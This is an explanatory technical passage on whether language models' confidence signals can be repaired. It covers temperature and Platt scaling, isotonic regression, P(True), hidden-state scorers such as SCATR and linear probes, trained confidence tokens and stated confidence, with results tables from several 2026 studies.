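Confidence may not help much when models give the same wrong answers. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) filtered candidates by average log-probability before voting, with 160 votes per question from each of four pools of models. Filtering raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.5 points in three pools. In the fourth, whose errors were the most correlated, it raised accuracy in six settings, lowered it in six and made no difference in four.

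Training also affects how useful confidence weights are. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two models with nearly equal single-answer accuracy. The model trained to separate right from wrong reasoning by confidence gained consistently more from a weighted vote than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Reasoning can even reverse the signal. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model Althoubi tested, answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but less likely to be right when it was on.

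## Can the signal be repaired?

The signal can be repaired only in part. Rescaling can make a confidence score match accuracy on questions like those used to fit it, but it improves the ranking of answers little or not at all. Scorers trained on labelled answers can rank better because they use information that the token probabilities leave out. Most of that improvement is in predicting which questions a model can answer, and less is in choosing among several answers to one question.

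### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for image classifiers, sets the softmax temperature, $T$, to the value that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled examples. If $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ on example $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct class, the loss is

$$L(T)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big(\log\sum_k e^{z_{ik}/T}-\frac{z_{iy_i}}{T}\Big)$$

This function is convex in $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. At that point the correct classes' logits have the same total as the rescaled probabilities $p_{ik}$ predict:

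$$\sum_i z_{iy_i}=\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}\,z_{ik}$$

The overconfident classifier from earlier has logits of 8, 4 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. It is right 80% of the time, and when it is wrong, the correct class is ranked second. The correct class's mean logit is therefore 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. At $T=2.32$ the probabilities are 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03, which give the same mean logit. The top-1 probability falls from 0.98 to 0.83, close to the accuracy. It stays above 0.80 because a single temperature has to fit all three probabilities.

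Because there is so little to fit, a few hundred labelled examples are usually enough. But the fit holds only for data similar to those examples, as Ovadia and colleagues showed in tests on corrupted images.

### What a temperature can reorder

Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so temperature scaling never changes the top choice for an input. Its effect on the order of different inputs depends on the number of classes. If $d_k$ is the gap between the top logit and that of rival $k$, the top-1 probability is

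$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+\sum_k e^{-d_k/T}}$$

With two classes, the input with the larger gap between its two logits has the higher top-1 probability at every temperature, so changing the temperature leaves the AUROC the same. With more classes, the order can change. For example, suppose input A has one class one logit below the top and eight others far enough below to ignore, while input B has nine classes three logits below the top. At temperature 1, A has the higher top-1 probability (0.73 against 0.69), but at temperature 0.5, B does (0.98 against 0.88).

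| Temperature | Top-1 probability, A | Top-1 probability, B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The ranking of the two inputs reverses at a temperature of about 0.91. At low temperatures the sum depends almost entirely on the closest alternative, which favours B. At high temperatures it depends on all the alternatives, which favours A because most of its alternatives score far below its top choice.

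Changing the temperature can reorder answers without improving the ranking. If A is right and B is wrong, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 ranks B above A. The fitting procedure minimizes log loss, so any improvement in ranking is a side effect. With two classes, changing the temperature cannot improve the ranking, and a user who wants to keep fewer answers can raise the threshold.

Applying a temperature to the logits at every token can change the ranking of candidate answers to a question, because each token has many alternatives, but applying an increasing function to each candidate's final score preserves the ranking. P(True) normalized over "True" and "False" has only two options, so a temperature never changes which candidate scores highest, though it can change how much each candidate counts in a weighted vote.

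### Platt scaling and binning

Platt scaling passes a score $z$ through a sigmoid with two fitted numbers:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha z+\beta)}}$$

The second number, $\beta$, can shift every probability up or down, which a temperature cannot do. The order of the probabilities stays the same as long as $\alpha$ is positive.

Binning replaces each score with the accuracy of the held-out answers in its bin. If answers scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 were right 70% of the time, new answers at 0.81 and 0.89 would both get 0.70, so the user could no longer rank them. Isotonic regression is a form of binning that chooses the bins from the data and never gives a higher score a lower probability.

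*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* applied both kinds of rescaling to the confidence Qwen3-14B stated in its answers. It fitted them on TriviaQA and used them unchanged on three other sets of factual questions.

| Confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.294 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
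| Isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.825 | 0.714 |

The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and 26% of the others. The rescaling was based on how often answers with a stated confidence of, say, 95 are right on TriviaQA, so it could not account for the new questions being harder. It would help someone estimate accuracy on more TriviaQA questions, but it would not help them decide which answers to keep.

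### P(True) with fitted rescaling

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested Platt scaling on P(True) in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. Qwen3-14B answered short factual questions without extended reasoning, then judged its own answers. The score $z$ was the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", and they fitted the scaling on 500 labelled TriviaQA answers.

They compared this with a trained selector, which was the same model with a small set of added weights. It learned to judge answers from 8,000 labelled examples, four for each of 2,000 questions. They then applied Platt scaling to its output too.

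A right answer earned $1-\tau$ points, a wrong one lost $\tau$, and abstaining earned nothing. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $\tau$. The last three columns show results averaged or pooled over $\tau=0.65$ and $\tau=0.85$.

| Test and score | AUROC | Brier score | Answers kept | Errors among kept | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
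| TriviaQA, raw P(True) | 0.78 | 0.314 | 71% | 36% | −7.5 |
| TriviaQA, rescaled P(True) | 0.78 | 0.189 | 20% | 23% | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA, trained selector | 0.85 | 0.154 | 31% | 15% | 4.2 |
| NQ-Open, raw P(True) | 0.65 | 0.544 | 51% | 70% | −22.9 |
| NQ-Open, rescaled P(True) | 0.65 | 0.237 | 11% | 64% | −3.1 |
| NQ-Open, trained selector | 0.79 | 0.172 | 10% | 43% | −1.2 |

Rescaling P(True) turned a loss into a small gain on TriviaQA by making the filter stricter. At $\tau=0.85$, only two of 2,000 answers passed the rescaled filter. The selector's advantage is clearest at $\tau=0.65$, where the selector and rescaled P(True) each kept about 40% of answers. Of the answers kept, 16% were wrong with the selector and 23% with rescaled P(True).

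The extra labels alone do not explain this. When Terven and colleagues fitted a rescaling of the original score to all 8,000 labels, it did no better than one fitted to 500. The rescaling formula has only two adjustable numbers and can't add information about a question or its answer.

Neither method transferred well to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Both lost points there, so refusing every question would have scored higher. Only about 30% of the answers that raw P(True) accepted were right, and the share among all answers was probably lower. Using that overall share as the estimate for every answer would give a Brier score of at most about 0.21, better than the 0.237 of rescaled P(True).

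The automatic grader accepted only exact matches with a reference answer. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that it had marked wrong were correct, but fixing these grades hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA.

These tests used one answer per question, so they concern which answers to keep, not which candidate to choose.

### SCATR, a scorer trained on hidden states

A model computes its logits from a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that summarizes the text so far. The output probabilities at one position reflect only what matters for predicting the next token, so the hidden state may contain more information about whether an answer is right.

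In *SCATR*, Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) first tried choosing programs by token probabilities alone. They computed five statistics from the ten most likely tokens at each position: top-k confidence, the median and variance of the log-probabilities, entropy, and the gap between the two highest probabilities. They averaged each over the last 2,048 tokens, and also tried top-k confidence over the whole output and over its least confident windows. Choosing by these scores did about as well as choosing at random. The comparison appears only in graphs, and the tables give no figures for random choice, so a small gain is possible.

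Their own method, SCATR, trains a scorer in four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each problem in a labelled set. A program counts as right if it passes all its tests, and a mathematical answer if it matches the solution.
2. They save the hidden state at the last token of each answer, from the model's second-to-last layer.
3. A small neural network, with two or three hidden layers and a few million weights, learns to predict from that hidden state whether the answer is right.
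4. For a new problem, the network scores each candidate and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Each scorer was trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same field: HumanEval and KodCode for programming, AIME and MATH-500 for mathematics. Each cell below gives three accuracies in percent, for selecting by the best of the confidence scores, selecting by SCATR, and a perfect selector that succeeds whenever any candidate is right.

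| Model | HumanEval | KodCode | AIME | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.7 / 93.2 / 93.9 | 83.8 / 86.8 / 94.5 | 93.3 / 89.8 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 95.0 / 97.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90.0 / 90.4 / 92.7 | 87.0 / 88.2 / 93.7 | 33.3 / 42.4 / 57.8 | 85.0 / 91.3 / 93.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.7 / 35.0 / 73.4 | 27.0 / 33.1 / 66.7 | not given | not given |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.1 / 59.3 / 87.4 | 61.3 / 67.1 / 90.8 | 52.2 / 48.9 / 68.9 | 88.1 / 88.3 / 94.9 |

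On programming problems, SCATR beat the best confidence score in all eight cases, by 3.1 points on average. Perfect selection would have gained 20.6 points, so SCATR achieved about 15% of the possible gain. With OLMo-2-7B on KodCode, at least one of the 16 programs was correct for two thirds of the problems, but SCATR chose a correct one for only a third.

Results in mathematics were less consistent. On AIME, SCATR did worse than the confidence score for two of the three models. Its 9-point gain for the third, Qwen3-30B-A3B, amounts to only a few problems. That model also did much worse on AIME than the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which suggests that many of its answers were unfinished. If so, a scorer that detected unfinished answers would improve accuracy a lot without evaluating any reasoning.

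Choosing the final answer with the highest total SCATR score, a form of weighted voting, worked better than choosing the single highest-scoring candidate in all six mathematical tests. The table reporting this does not include a plain majority vote, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the scorer rather than from voting.

SCATR needs labels from the model it will score, because every model has its own hidden states. For GPT-OSS-20B on KodCode, a scorer trained on all 164 HumanEval problems reached 86.8%. Training on a quarter of them gave 84.7%, and training on a tenth, or about 16 problems, gave 78.8%, which is worse than the confidence score's 83.8%. The choice of layer mattered less. A scorer that used a layer only 15% of the way through the model still reached 84.6%.

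Shyamal and colleagues compared SCATR with two scorers that need more computation. The first, a fine-tuned copy of the model, did better than SCATR in six of ten tests but took hundreds of times as long to score an answer. The second was ReasonFlux-1.5B, a separate network trained to grade reasoning. SCATR did better than ReasonFlux-1.5B in seven of eight programming tests, but worse than a version with 7 billion parameters on all three sets of mathematics problems.

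Transfer from mathematics to programming is riskier than transfer between two sets of programming problems. Shyamal and colleagues tested transfer from mathematics only with the fine-tuned copies. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on HumanEval fell from 92.3% to 91.0% when the scorer was trained on AIME instead of KodCode, but Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 63.5% to 49.6%. A SCATR scorer trained on both fields did about as well on programming as one trained on programming alone.

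SCATR is meant for choosing among candidates, and its score is unsuitable for estimating accuracy, although the "C" in its name stands for "calibrated". During training, the loss for right answers has a weight $w$ equal to the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. The score that minimizes this loss, for an answer with probability $p$ of being right, is

$$f=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

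If 90% of the training answers are right, $w$ is 1/9, and an answer with a 90% chance of being right gets a score of 0.5. The weighting doesn't change the order of the answers, and Platt scaling on unweighted labels could correct the probabilities.

### A well-calibrated probe that selects poorly

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used a simpler scorer, a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fitted weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a sigmoid. The probe uses the hidden state from just before the answer, after the model has finished reasoning. Another language model provided the probe's labels by grading answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions.

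The next table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The last three columns give accuracy in percent with 32 candidates per question.

| Dataset | ECE | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, same question | Highest probe score | Majority vote | Any candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.015 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 31.5 | 30.6 | 44.7 |
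| NQ-Open | 0.078 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 69.5 |
| SimpleQA | 0.075 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 24.6 |

The probe was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, which had an ECE ranging from 0.178 on TriviaQA to 0.661 on SimpleQA. It also ranked answers to different questions well on three of the four datasets. But it was no better than majority vote at choosing among candidate answers to the same question. Averaged over this model and Ministral-3-8B, the probe chose a correct answer on 38.1% of questions and the vote on 38.7%, although 54.6% of questions had at least one correct candidate.

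The two AUROC columns show why. The probe mainly detects whether the model is likely to answer a question correctly, which is the same for all 32 candidates. Its AUROC among answers to the same question was 0.65 overall, little better than the 0.64 from counting how often each answer appeared. Bulut found a more extreme version of this weakness in a predictor that read the hidden state after only a few tokens.

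The probe transferred well to other factual questions, but only partly to mathematics. On MATH-500 it still ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.64 for stated confidence. But its ECE rose to 0.398. The model got 94% of the problems right, so if the probe was underconfident throughout, its average estimate was about 55%. A user could still keep the top-scoring answers, but would need some labelled mathematics problems to recalibrate the scores before reading them as probabilities.

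Both SCATR and the probe require access to hidden states, which rules out commercial models that return only text.

### Trained confidence tokens

Another approach is to train the model itself to produce a better probability. Yaldiz and colleagues did this with the answer token. The separate pair of tokens that Fan and colleagues train has no other use, so its probabilities don't depend on how strongly the reasoning points to an answer. After its answer and a short analysis of its own uncertainty, the model reaches a reserved position where the confidence is

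$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

Here $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the logits of the "high" and "low" tokens. The model never has to write a number. Training minimizes the squared difference between $c$ and a target, alongside the usual reinforcement learning for correct answers. The target mixes the outcome $a$ of this attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong) with the average outcome $\bar a$ of eight attempts at the same question:

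$$t=\gamma a+(1-\gamma)\bar a$$

Averaging makes the target less noisy, but it also pulls the confidence towards the question's success rate. Fan and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence under this loss is

$$c^*=\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)\,p(x),\qquad \lambda=\gamma+\frac{1-\gamma}{8}$$

where $\mu$ is the attempt's own chance of being right and $p(x)$ is the model's success rate on the question. With $\gamma=0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.56. An attempt with a 90% chance of being right, on a question that the model solves half the time, should get a confidence of about 0.73. The average over attempts is still correct, and so is the order within a question, but the differences between candidates shrink by almost half.

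Qwen3-8B was trained with the method separately on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically. On mathematics, the most confident half of answers was 98.6% accurate, compared with 92.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning with a stated confidence and 95.8% for the best rival method. On programming, the figures were 88.5%, 79.7% and 86.3%. Better ranking explains only part of these gains, because the method also raised overall accuracy by giving more weight in training to outcomes that the confidence had failed to predict.

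The improvement in calibration persisted when the mathematics model was tested on programming and the programming model on mathematics. This is a harder transfer test than moving between sets of trivia questions. The results support using the trained tokens to estimate accuracy and decide which answers to keep.

### Asking the model for a number

Stated confidence needs no labels and no access to probabilities or hidden states. Whether it works better than token probability appears to depend on whether the model reasons first. Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probability was better when models answered medical questions directly. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Qwen3-14B reasoned first, and stated confidence ranked its TriviaQA answers better, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.64 for the mean probability of the answer's tokens. On the other factual questions, the AUROCs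 were 0.72 and 0.59. This fits the finding that an answer token after written reasoning mostly copies a conclusion the model has already written.

The main weakness of stated confidence is that models use only a few high numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics problem from three open models. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their confidence clustered at the same high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

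Rewarding a model for good calibration does not necessarily fix this. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correctness minus the squared error of its stated confidence, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise. The trained model got 39% fewer problems right on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, yet its average confidence was only 10% lower.

They explain this by how reinforcement learning updates a model. Suppose the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and that value earns an average reward of $u_i$. The gradient for its logit $\eta_i$ is

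$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all values. If a model states 0.3 only once in a hundred attempts, the push towards saying 0.3 is multiplied by 0.01, however much better that value would be rewarded. Training mostly shifts probability among the few high numbers that the model already uses.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question, grade them, and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the answer's grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question that the model solves 40% of the time, right answers get 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. They then train on equal numbers of answers at each confidence value, so that the model learns to use the whole range. The model learns confidence from all the answers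 but reasoning only from the right ones. They report better calibration and ranking with five reinforcement learning methods, tested on 16 mathematical and general reasoning benchmarks.

If token probabilities are available, a user can also make the stated number more informative without any training, by averaging the numbers the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. A model that gives "95" a probability of 0.95 and "60" a probability of 0.05 will usually write "95", and so will one that gives them 0.70 and 0.30, but the expected values are 93 and 85. Fan and colleagues computed these expected values for the methods they compared with their own. For Qwen3-8B before training, this raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.64 to 0.77 but lowered the ECE only from 0.47 to 0.44.

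*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* combined the two approaches by teaching a model to state the probe's score. It replaced the confidence numbers in the model's own TriviaQA answers with the probe's estimates and fine-tuned a base model on the edited answers. On the three other sets of factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.78. The same fine-tuning with the original numbers left the ECE at 0.522. Building the training data requires hidden states, but the finished model reports its confidence as ordinary text.

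Using the probe's average score for each question as the target for all its answers reduced the ECE further, to 0.099. That target is useful for deciding which questions to trust the model on, but it doesn't train the model to state higher confidence for a right candidate than for a wrong one on the same question.

None of these estimates reliably exposed mistakes that the model made consistently. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Qwen3-14B sometimes chose the same wrong option whatever order the options were in. On those questions, its stated confidence averaged 0.89 and the probe's score averaged 0.67. After the model was trained on the probe's scores, its stated confidence still averaged 0.69.
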